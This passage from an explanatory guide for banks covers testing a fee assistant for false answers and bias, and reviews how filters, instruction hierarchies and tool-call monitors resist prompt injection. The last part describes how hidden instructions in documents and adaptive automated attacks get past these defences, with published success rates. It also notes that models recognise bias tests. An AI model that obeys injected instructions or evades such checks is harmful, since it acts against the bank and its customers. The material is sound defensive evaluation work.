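where pᵢ is the share of replies in group i. Suppose the assistant answers a refund question ten times. Seven replies mean "yes, within 60 days", two mean "no" and one means "yes, within 90 days". The entropy is about 1.16 bits. If all ten agreed it would be zero. The bank could send any question above some chosen value to an employee. Ten answers cost roughly ten times as much as one, so this may suit testing, or a few sensitive topics, better than every conversation.

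The grouping can go wrong, and the result depends partly on the rule used. Garcia-Lorite and Merino, who work at the Spanish bank BBVA and the insurer VidaCaixa, asked a small Google model to classify a borrower's risk. With one prompt, some replies began with the wrong category and then gave the right one. Counting only the first category made the model look unreliable, while counting the whole reply gave it a score of 100% correct.

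Low entropy can also hide how much an answer depends on the wording of the question. Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked the same model 50 times for the single best music album ever. At the lowest randomness setting, it named *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 90% of replies, with an entropy of only 0.47 bits. When they did not limit the reply to one title, it produced ranked lists that usually placed that album third or fourth. The album question has no true answer, but questions about overdraft fees do, and customers phrase them in many ways. Testers should therefore repeat each question in different words as well as in the same words.

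### A second model as judge

When a second model grades the replies, its mistakes become part of the result. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) tested this with about 100,000 pieces of code that contained deliberate fabrications. Three small OpenAI models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.4-mini, judged each piece without being told about the fabrications. They missed them 78% of the time on average, and all three caught the fabrication in only 4.6% of cases.

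A panel of three judges would not protect a bank well, even if their mistakes were independent. Fakes that fooled 78% of judges on average would still get past all three about half the time (0.78³ ≈ 47%). In practice, judges tend to make mistakes on the same examples. For invented software packages, 83.5% of the fakes fooled the whole panel. A made-up package name looks exactly like a real one, so a judge can't tell them apart without looking the name up.

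Strong models wrote these fakes when asked to produce convincing errors, so the figures overstate how often a judge would miss an ordinary mistake. A judge used by a bank still needs to look up the bank's policy, because it cannot verify a 60-day refund window from the assistant's reply alone.

Showing the judge worked examples also helps. Before it grades a new summary, the FaithJudge method gives it several other summaries of the same document in which people have marked the errors. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster*, this method agreed with human graders much more often than judging without examples or using a specially trained detector. But somebody has to mark examples for each document, and again whenever it changes, which is feasible for a fee schedule but hardly practical for every letter a customer might upload.

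### Fixed rules for figures and policies

Some statements can be worked out without a language model. In Garcia-Lorite and Merino's borrower test, the prompt gave an annual income of €60,000, debt payments of €24,000, no missed payments, and the rules for low, medium and high risk. Debt payments were therefore 40% of income, which the rules class as medium risk. Across 100 runs of each version of the question, the model sometimes answered "high". Asking it to review the ratio first did not fix the problem, and some rewordings made it worse.

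Three lines of ordinary code would get this right every time. Similarly, the fee assistant's model can work out which fee the customer means, and software can insert the amount, the deadline and the approved policy wording. The model can still write the surrounding sentences. A final check can block any reply containing a dollar amount or date that the software did not supply.

Putting the rule in the model's instructions is much weaker. In the album test, Garcia-Lorite and Merino added the sentence "I don't like The Dark Side of the Moon". The share of replies naming that album fell from 90% to zero at the lowest randomness setting, and from 88% and 82% to 4% at the two higher ones. The reduction of about 95% at the higher settings would be poor for a rule about customers' legal rights, though excellent for a filter on opening hours.

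Fixed rules can still fail, because the model may pick the wrong fee, the table may be out of date, or the customer may ask something that no rule covers. The first two faults are easy to test for because the correct output is known in advance. In the third case, the bank must again choose between having the model decline to answer and letting it write freely. A bank could reasonably require fixed text for eligibility, deadlines and rights, and accept a measured error rate for the rest.

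### What an error-free test can show

Suppose the bank tests the assistant on 300 questions and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of finding no errors would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 0.99%. The bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, or 10,000 errors per million answers.

As a rule of thumb, if a test of n questions finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. To lower that bound to 100 errors per million answers, the bank would need to test about 30,000 questions without finding an error. At two minutes per answer, human graders would need 1,000 hours. A single error in the original 300 questions would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

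Even the 1% figure rests on three assumptions that often fail:

- The tests are independent. If the bank asked 30 questions in ten wordings each, it may have learned little more than 30 separate questions would show, and the bound for a new question could be nearly 10%.
- The grader finds every error. A judge that missed 78% of them, like the panel above, would turn the 1% bound into about 4.5%.
- The average is what matters. If one question in a hundred concerns a bereavement, a random sample of 300 contains about three. Three correct answers are compatible with an error rate on that subject of up to 63%.

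The last problem is the most serious for a bank, because mistakes on rare subjects often do the most harm. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend scoring each subject separately, which solves the problem but requires more grading. With ten sensitive subjects and 300 questions on each, the bank needs 3,000 graded answers to claim a 1% bound for each subject, which is a lot of work but feasible. If the assistant also carries out tasks, a bound on single answers will understate the risk, since errors can build up over many steps.

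### Realistic questions and model updates

A measured rate of false output applies only to questions like those in the test. In *Refusing the Impossible*, 17 models faced 270 requests to write code with things that don't exist. They invented packages for npm, a library of JavaScript software, on 94% of prompts, but invented Java components on only 33%. Larger models did better but showed the same pattern, at 87% and 15%. Every model failed on 11 of the 270 prompts and no model failed on another 10, so a tester could get almost any result from these models by choosing the prompts.

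Bank staff are likely to write unrepresentative test questions without meaning to, because they know the fee schedule and use its language. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* describes the same problem in legal tests. People without a lawyer use everyday words, leave out facts and repeat popular misconceptions. The most worrying outcome, according to the paper, is that a model accepts the mistaken premise and builds on it, though this is presented as a plausible expectation, not a measured result. A bank customer might similarly ask, "Since you always waive the first overdraft fee, when do I get my $35?" A good test set would include many questions like this, preferably taken from real conversations with the personal details removed.

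Published rankings can't replace this work. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes benchmarking, which ranks models against each other, from evaluation, which determines whether a system meets the expectations for a particular use. Some benchmarks come closer to a bank's needs than a general quiz does. Artificial Analysis runs one, τ³-Banking, in which agents search a large set of documents and resolve customer support cases. It could help a bank choose a model, but it contains none of the bank's own policies.

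Old test results may not hold for a new model version, even one that is better overall. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a net score on AA-Omniscience 7 points higher than that of Opus 4.8. But it also answered more often when uncertain, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. A bank that upgraded on the net score alone would not have noticed that the new model guessed more often.

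Garcia-Lorite and Merino recommend detecting such shifts by saving the distribution of answers to each test question and comparing it with the new version's. One measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in each category. Suppose the old version gave 94% right answers, declined 4% and got 2% wrong, and the new one gives 95%, 0% and 5%. The distance is ½(1 + 4 + 3) = 4 points. This measures how much the answers changed but not whether they improved, so someone still has to compare the categories to see that wrong answers more than doubled while accuracy rose.

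A small test can miss even a doubling of the error rate. If an update raised the rate from 1% to 2%, a new run of 300 questions would still show three errors or fewer about 15% of the time. The bank will learn more by putting the same questions to both versions and having people grade only the answers whose meaning has changed. It should do this before customers see the new version, and will need the provider to keep the old one available until the grading is finished.

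## Whether bias can be tested in open-ended text

Accurate replies can still be unfair. Suppose two customers ask a bank's fee assistant about the same $35 charge. Both replies quote the fee schedule correctly and would pass a grounding check, but the assistant tells only one customer that she can ask for a refund.

Lenders test for bias by comparing approval rates and prices across groups. The same comparison is easy to make when a language model produces a decision or a number. It is harder to make for conversations, because somebody has to decide which differences between two texts matter.

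### Decisions, service and content

The right test depends on the kind of bias. The table shows what each kind might look like in the fee assistant.

| Kind of bias | Example | Test that fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal decisions | It approves refunds more often for one group | Compare approval rates, and repeat the same request under different names | Rates among real customers can differ for legitimate reasons |
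| Unequal quality of service | It gives vaguer answers to customers who write imperfect English | Run matched conversations and grade each for accuracy, completeness and any mention of refunds | Graders may disagree or share the bias |
| Demeaning content | It assumes that a customer with a foreign name can't manage money | Search replies for insults and stereotypes, then have people read the flagged ones and a random sample | Cases are rare, so averages hide them |

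A model can also treat groups unequally by refusing to answer more often for one than for another. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) asked Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to assess mortgage applications that stated the applicant's race. It answered nearly every request about a white applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant, even with up to ten attempts. A bank that compared only the completed answers would miss this difference.

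A stereotype in the model's associations is weaker evidence. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a model may link a surname with elite universities without favouring it in a decision, so the bank has to test the decision itself.

### The adverse impact ratio and paired tests

The adverse impact ratio is the approval rate of the less favoured group divided by that of the more favoured group. If the assistant approves refunds for 60 of 100 customers in one group and 45 of 100 in another, the ratio is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. US employment guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as a warning sign.

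With so few customers, the result is imprecise. The 95% interval for the gap is

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.45 × 0.55/100) = 0.15 ± 0.137,

or from about 1 to 29 percentage points. The matching interval for the ratio runs from 0.57 to 0.98. So there is probably a real gap, but the bank can't tell whether the true ratio is below the benchmark. Even with 1,000 customers in each group and the same approval rates, the interval would be 0.69 to 0.82, which still includes 0.8.

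The ratio also depends on which outcome the bank counts. If it approves 99% of one group and 97% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.98, close to parity, but the second group is denied three times as often. Outside mortgages, US lenders generally can't ask applicants for their race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses, which adds error.

A low ratio isn't enough to identify its cause. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) found that automated underwriting systems that aren't given applicants' race still approve minority applicants less often. Differences in observable risk, such as credit scores, explained most of the racial gap in lenders' denials.

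In paired testing, a tester submits two applications that are identical except for a name or another signal of group membership. Any consistent difference between the responses must come from that signal. The method comes from field experiments in which researchers sent employers matching résumés under different names.

Only the pairs that get different decisions are informative. Suppose the bank runs 100 refund requests under two sets of names, and the assistant approves 60 under one set and 45 under the other. Perhaps 15 decisions changed, all in the same direction. Or perhaps 35 changed in one direction and 20 in the other, which gives the same totals. McNemar's test tells these cases apart:

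χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c),

where b and c are the numbers of pairs that changed in each direction. A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The statistic is 13.1 in the first case, which is strong evidence of bias, and 3.6 in the second, which falls just short.

Because a language model's answers can vary between runs, testers should also run each request twice under the same name. If the decision changes in 8% of those repeats and in 9% of the runs where the name is changed, the name has little effect.

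### What the lending and hiring experiments found

Bowen and colleagues took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, combining two races (Black and white) with three credit scores. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants with identical finances, and recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. For applicants with low credit scores, the approval gap was 13.3 points. The eight models tested, all from April 2024 or earlier, each recommended higher rates for Black applicants.

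These prompts stated the applicant's race, which a real lender would be unlikely to do. When only names signalled race, the gaps were much smaller, at 1.3 points for approval and 0.10 points for interest. The approval gap still means 13 fewer approvals per 1,000 applicants.

Later hiring experiments often found bias in the opposite direction. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés with different names and told them not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. When the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

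Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. When three leading models had to explain their reasoning before answering, the racial gap disappeared, but it returned when the employer wanted only the top 10% of candidates. The written explanations never mentioned race or gender, so a reviewer checking them for signs of bias would have found none.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models from different years on 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in having a distinctively Black or white name. Each model decided whether to interview each candidate. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured the white name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 percentage points, and four showed no clear difference. A bank should therefore test for bias in both directions.

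Pairing also makes bias easier to detect. A test with 1,000 pairs would detect a bias like GPT-3.5 Turbo's about three times in four. If the bank instead compared two separate groups of 1,000, and approved about half of each, the 95% interval would extend about 4.4 points either side of the estimate, twice the size of the gap.

The newest models appear even less biased. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five of them, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

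This is good evidence that current models no longer react strongly to names in simple tasks. But the prompts were deliberately minimal, and Karvonen and Marks also found almost no bias until they added realistic details. The experiment also used only 12 basic profiles in each field. A bank should repeat the test with its own instructions and documents before relying on the result.

### Bias in reasons and wording

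A model can make equal decisions and still give unequal reasons for them. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, tested four small open models on mortgage applications that real lenders had denied. They presented each of 8,373 applications twice: once with its actual neighbourhood, where many residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian, and once with a mostly white neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances stayed the same.

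Three of the models denied the minority-neighbourhood version more often, by as much as 20.6 points for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York. The fourth, Mistral-7B, made nearly equal decisions but gave different reasons. When it denied both versions of an application from those New York neighbourhoods, it gave "Other" as the reason for 51.3% of the minority versions and 7.7% of the white ones.

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires US lenders to give specific reasons for a denial. An applicant can't correct or dispute a reason listed as "Other". A bank that compared only denial rates would have cleared Mistral-7B, so banks should compare the reasons as well.

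These gaps may differ in size in a bank's own system. The prompts stated the percentage of minority residents, which a lender need not supply. They also omitted credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. Agarwal and colleagues used older models and a prompt format that three of the models had not been trained on.

In open-ended text, two outputs about the same person can show opposite biases. Most of the later models that Gao and colleagues tested were more likely to select women for interview. But when Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries from matched résumés, all five gave men higher figures, by about 1% to 3%. The résumés also differed in wording, such as "empathetic" for women and "decisive" for men, and this accounted for much of the gap. Measuring the effect of a name alone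 requires résumés that are otherwise identical.

Some unfair treatment does not consistently disadvantage any one group. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries, each with three factual sentences and a final sentence on the candidate's fit for the job. Changing the candidate's name hardly affected the factual sentences but sometimes changed the final one, for example from saying that the candidate had "the ability to direct staff" to crediting them with "staff management".

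The researchers then gave only the final sentence to a second model, which scored the candidate out of 10. No group did consistently better. But with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, scores for the same résumé under eight names differed by at least two points in 14% of cases, compared with 5.4% when the model read the résumé directly. An adverse impact ratio would not reveal this variation, although some candidates could lose an interview because of how a summary happened to be worded.

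Most of this instability had little to do with names. In 72% to 88% of the cases where the wording changed by an unusually large amount with a new name, it also changed that much when the same name was run again. The fee assistant's testers could repeat each conversation a few times and send the unstable ones to a person. The repeat runs take little compute and don't require any data on race.

### Why a provider's benchmark may not predict bias

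A bank that relies on the bias benchmark scores published by model providers may miss bias, because some benchmarks fail to detect it. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compared ten bias tests on ten leading models. Eight detected gender bias. The other two, including the widely used BBQ, found almost none because the models had learned to give neutral answers to direct questions about stereotypes.

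The tests also ranked the models differently. Agreement between the rankings was 0.07, no better than chance, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. When a test forced the models to choose between equal candidates, they mostly favoured women, but their free writing followed the usual stereotypes. So a model that scores well on one test may do badly on another, and perhaps neither test resembles a conversation about fees. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) also found that widely used methods produced different rankings.

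Models can also recognise a typical bias test. When Vohra and Ravikiran presented the same profile under four names, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked the purpose of such a request, they nearly always identified it as a bias test. They also gave ties when the profiles differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties do not show that they were hiding a preference. Identical profiles reveal very little, and testers learn more from realistic cases of varying quality, with names balanced across them.

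The bank's own design can introduce bias too. In the same experiment, the candidate listed first gained about a tenth of a place in the ranking, as large an effect as any found for race. A provider can't test for this in advance because it doesn't know how each bank will order its lists, what its instructions will be or which documents its search will retrieve.

### Comparing the mitigations

The simplest mitigation is an instruction in the prompt. Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias", which eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest gap from 0.35 to 0.14 points. Telling it to comply with fair lending law worked less well, reducing the approval gap by about 70% and the interest gap by about 30%.

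Instructions worked less well in other experiments. Those that Karvonen and Marks tried failed when the prompt was made realistic. Agarwal and colleagues found that telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore neighbourhood demographics cut its average denial gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but asking it to act as a fair lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Their instructions also made the models cite "Other" as the reason more often for minority neighbourhoods. An instruction is worth including, but the bank has to test it in the full prompt and should check that the bias hasn't moved from the decisions to the reasons.

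Removing names and addresses is sensible when the model doesn't need them. The fee assistant can work from an account reference while other software handles the customer's name. But other signals of identity often remain. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested also reacted to membership of a college's alumni group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models discriminated on dialect alone and résumés still revealed identity after personal details were removed. The assistant has to read what customers write, so the bank can't remove their writing style.

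Fixed decision rules are more reliable. If the bank's software refunds the first overdraft fee in any 12 months, two customers with the same fee record get the same decision, whatever their names. The rule can still be unfair. If it also required a balance of $1,000, it would exclude poorer customers, and the bank would need to compare approval rates across groups to see the effect.

Karvonen and Marks instead changed the model's internal calculations. They averaged the numbers inside the model for text associated with each of two groups, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction linked to race or gender. As the model processed a new résumé, they moved its position along that direction to the midpoint between the groups:

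v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v is the list of numbers at one layer of the model, u is the direction and b is the midpoint. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1 point. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The method needs access to the model's internals, so a bank that rents a model over the internet usually can't use it.

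Information about race can also remain inside a model that makes equal decisions. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a draft by two Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity, reports tests of open models on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. Approval rates were equal for Black and white names, but when the researchers amplified the internal difference between the two sets of names, they could reverse nearly all decisions of certain kinds. They also created consistent bias by retraining fewer than 6,000 of the model's adjustable values. Ordinary customers can't do either, but the results are a good reason to repeat bias tests after any further training, even training unrelated to race.

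Lending decisions are usually best made without a language model. Tripathy and Buckmann note that language models typically predict credit risk from tables of figures less well than established models do, so the bank loses little by leaving them out. A language model could still help applicants fill in forms, but the bank would then have to check that it helps everyone equally, because applicants who give up halfway never reach the credit model.

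In the fee assistant, software should decide who qualifies for a refund and add the same sentence about the refund to every eligible customer's reply. That would fix the unequal treatment of the two customers with the $35 charge. Testers could then focus on the rest of the conversation, such as whether the assistant understands imperfect English.

### US law on disparate impact

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, where someone gets a different decision because of race or another protected characteristic, from disparate impact, where a neutral rule harms one group more without sufficient justification. Paired tests are used to check for disparate treatment, and the adverse impact ratio is used to check for disparate impact. A bank that finds a low ratio can't correct it by just approving more applicants from one group, because that would be disparate treatment. It has to look for a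 different rule that serves the same purpose but harms that group less.

Congress wrote disparate impact in employment into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. An executive order in April 2025 directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but it couldn't repeal the statute, so job applicants can still sue. New York City also requires automated hiring tools to undergo annual bias audits that report impact ratios by sex and race.

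The main test case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in which Derek Mobley sued the software company in 2023, claiming that its screening algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In 2024 the court let him argue that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that used its software. In June 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). Gao and colleagues describe these as class-action claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and older workers.

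The judge also doubted Workday's argument that California's civil rights laws don't apply, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. No court has yet found that the software discriminated, but vendors now have a strong reason to test their products. Employers should ask for the results and still test the decisions they make with those products.

The law on credit is less settled. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't mention disparate impact, although Regulation B long recognised it. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes that regulation, proposed to end that recognition, so lenders can no longer assume that federal credit rules require them to justify unequal effects. Mortgages also come under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under that law in 2015. States can act too.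 In July 2025 the student lender Earnest paid Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that included disparate impact from its AI underwriting.

Paired tests should therefore come first for any application that affects credit, because disparate treatment remains illegal whatever happens to Regulation B. Lenders should also keep measuring approval rates by group for mortgages and in states that enforce disparate impact, and employers should keep measuring hiring rates by group. Both should save the model version, the full prompt and the reasons given with each decision, because a lawsuit may come years later, after the provider has retired the model and nobody can rerun the test.

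## How far filters and model training stop prompt injection

Attackers search for an assistant's errors, whereas bias testers can treat errors as accidents. If one hidden instruction in a thousand gets past a bank's defences, an attacker can keep rewriting his until one works. Security engineers therefore tell banks to assume that injection will sometimes succeed and to limit the damage in advance. Developers of models and filters have tried to make successful attacks so rare that a bank could treat them as an ordinary operating loss. Their 2026 results are far better than those of a year earlier, but the headline percentages are easy to misread.

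### How the defences work

An injection classifier is usually a small model trained on examples of attacks and ordinary text. It gives each new text a score, and the application blocks or flags anything above a threshold. The bank can run it on all of the language model's input, including uploaded letters, retrieved documents and the results of tool calls. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also interrupts more honest customers.

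The bank can also check outputs, and simple rules often work well for this. For example, Google removes suspicious links from its Gemini assistant's replies, which targets the kind of channel EchoLeak used to get data out of Copilot. Google also uses input classifiers, asks users to confirm certain actions, and tells them about attacks it has dealt with.

Marking untrusted text takes little effort. The application puts special characters around the customer's letter and tells the model to treat the text between them as material to read, without following any instructions in it. A variant repeats the customer's request after the letter to keep the model on task. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that emphasizing the real task this way does little against a hidden instruction disguised as a necessary step in that task.

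Developers can also train the model itself to rank instructions by their source, which is called an instruction hierarchy. The provider's rules come first, then those of the business that built the application, then the user's requests. Text from documents, web pages and tools comes last and has no authority of its own. Developers train the model on many cases where two levels conflict and reward it for following the higher one. The fee assistant should then follow the bank's refund rule even if a customer writes that the rule has changed.

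Much of the recent progress comes from generating these training cases automatically. OpenAI built an attacking model called GPT-Red and rewarded it for finding successful attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI then trained its own products against such attackers. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the aim as resisting malicious instructions while still completing legitimate tasks. Google DeepMind (2025) took a similar approach with Gemini. An automated system wrote injections that tried to extract sensitive information, and the researchers trained Gemini to ignore them and carry out the user's original request. Training must also reward the model for finishing the task, because a model that stopped at every suspicious sentence would resist all attacks but be useless.

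Tool-call monitoring happens later, when the model proposes an action. A guard model or a fixed rule compares that action with the customer's request before the software carries it out. If the customer only asked why the bank charged her $35, a refund to an unfamiliar account is suspicious, however innocent her letter looked. *StepGuard* (2026) trains a guard model to make this check at every step of a task.

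A guard that reads the letter can be misled by the same hidden text as the model it supervises. Showing it only the customer's request and the proposed action is safer, though it may then block a step that the letter made necessary. This restriction helps much less when the customer is the attacker, since her own request will make the refund look legitimate. Checking every action also takes computing power. OpenAI monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra in its external deployment, mainly for misbehaviour by the model itself, and reports a "significant compute cost".

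### How testers count successes

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. The tester's choices can move this rate from nearly zero to nearly 100%.

One of these choices is the attacker's goal. In Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, an attack has to extract sensitive information from a range of conversations that the attacker has never seen. This is harder than getting the model to write something odd, so the same model could have a low attack success rate on Google's test and a high one on an easier test.

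The number of attempts matters even more. Testers often report the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over many scenarios. If a single attempt succeeds in scenario i with probability pᵢ, and attempts are independent, this is the average of

1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.

A bank can't tell from the average single-attempt success rate how much an attacker would gain by trying repeatedly. Suppose the average is 10% across ten scenarios. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success in every scenario, an attacker who makes ten attempts at each should break into about 65% of them. If attempts always succeed in one scenario and never in the other nine, the figure stays at 10% however many attempts the attacker makes.

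The security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with very strong prompt injection attacks. They succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had carried the same independent 4.7% chance, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. So the attacks failed in some scenarios however often the testers tried, but repeated attempts succeeded in most of them.

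Test results also depend on whether the attacker adapts to the defence. In a static test, the tester runs a fixed list of known attacks, many of which developers have already seen and trained against. An adaptive tester studies the defence and revises the attack based on the results. SecurityWeek describes an automated version in which a program writes several attacks, discards those that fail, develops the promising ones and repeats the process until one works. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had originally reported attack success rates close to zero.

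A static test is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. Adaptive tests can make a defence look weaker than it is, because researchers usually give the attacker plenty of computing power and sometimes let it see inside the model. In one of Google's tests, the attacking program gets a probability score after each try that shows whether it is getting closer, while somebody attacking the fee assistant sees only the replies.

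### The AgentDojo benchmark

The results described earlier for CaMeL and competing defenses come from *AgentDojo* (2024), the best-known test of this kind. Each of its 629 security cases pairs an everyday task with an attacker's goal. Testers score each run on whether the agent finished the user's task and, separately, on whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

Scoring both security and task completion was a good decision, since it exposes defences that gain security by completing fewer tasks. The weakness is the attacks, which the AgentDojo paper described as relatively simple. Two years later, leading models resist them almost completely, as GPT-5.5 did in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues. OpenAI has also retired two of its own injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them.

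A vendor's advertised near-zero attack success rate on the original AgentDojo attacks is very weak evidence of security. The AgentDojo tasks are still useful if the tester supplies better attacks, as *AutoDojo* did. *StepGuard* also uses the newer AgentDyn tasks, which a guard will fail if it blocks every outside instruction.

### What the developers report

Anthropic and OpenAI publish prompt injection results in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The table takes OpenAI's figures from its GPT-6 Astra card and Anthropic's from news coverage of three cards. The news site VentureBeat covered the cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covered the third.

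| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 78.6%; 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | 7.0%; 2.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
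| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own indirect attacks | 1 | 0.2% |

Both companies have improved greatly on their own earlier models. OpenAI cut its Gray Swan rate by about two-thirds between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic more than halved its rate between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. Because of these improvements, views of prompt injection formed in 2025 are out of date.

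The comparison between companies is less reliable, because Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions in early 2026 and may have used a different set for Opus 5. In the Anthropic figures, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in coding tests, yet the later Opus 4.8 failed against 7% of single attempts. Either the attacks had improved or the model had got worse, and the figures alone don't show which.

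The two results for GPT-6 Astra differ about fortyfold. The number of attempts explains some of the gap, but 15 independent attempts with a 0.2% chance each would produce at least one success only about 3% of the time, not 8.5%. A likelier reason is that OpenAI's own test uses GPT-Red, and Astra's training was also based on GPT-Red's attacks. For its jailbreak tests, OpenAI wrote half the prompts with an attacker it had kept out of training, but the card mentions no such precaution for injection. The outside test is probably the better guide to how well the model will resist an unfamiliar attacker.

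OpenAI reports 99.99% resistance to direct attacks, in which users try to override the instructions of the business that built the application. This is the more relevant figure for a customer who types her own injection into the fee assistant. But OpenAI describes the test as saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish a very good model from a perfect one.

Results don't carry over to related models either. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, compared with 99.79% for Astra. At those rates, a bank that switched from Astra to Sol after launch would see 2.87% of indirect attacks succeed instead of 0.21%, nearly 14 times as many.

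Google's clearest figures are older. In an email test with an adaptive attacker, the attack success rate fell from 99.8% for Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% for Gemini 2.5, according to SecurityWeek. Gemini 4 is probably much harder to attack. The security company PromptArmor says its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only one known to have produced a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark gives agents long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it gains from finding them, but if its claim is right, Gemini 4 Carbon was vulnerable despite a perfect record on earlier tests.

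Filters can greatly improve a well-trained model's resistance to prompt injection, or barely change it. Anthropic tested its Chrome browser agent with a program that combined attack techniques known to be effective. With Opus 4.5 and no added safeguards, 8.0% of attacks succeeded. The first set of safeguards reduced that to 7.6%, and an improved set reduced it to 1.4%. Three other models showed the same pattern. A bank that only asks a vendor whether its product has injection filters won't learn how well they work.

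### Two hundred attempts at a 99% filter

Suppose a filter stops 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent of the others. The probability that at least one of 200 gets through is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

Against a filter that stops 99% of attempts, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding within 69 attempts and an 87% chance within 200. A filter that stops 99.9% lowers the chance within 200 attempts to 18%, but the attacker can get back to 87% by trying 2,000 times. Automated attempts take little effort, so a tenfold better filter may only delay the attacker.

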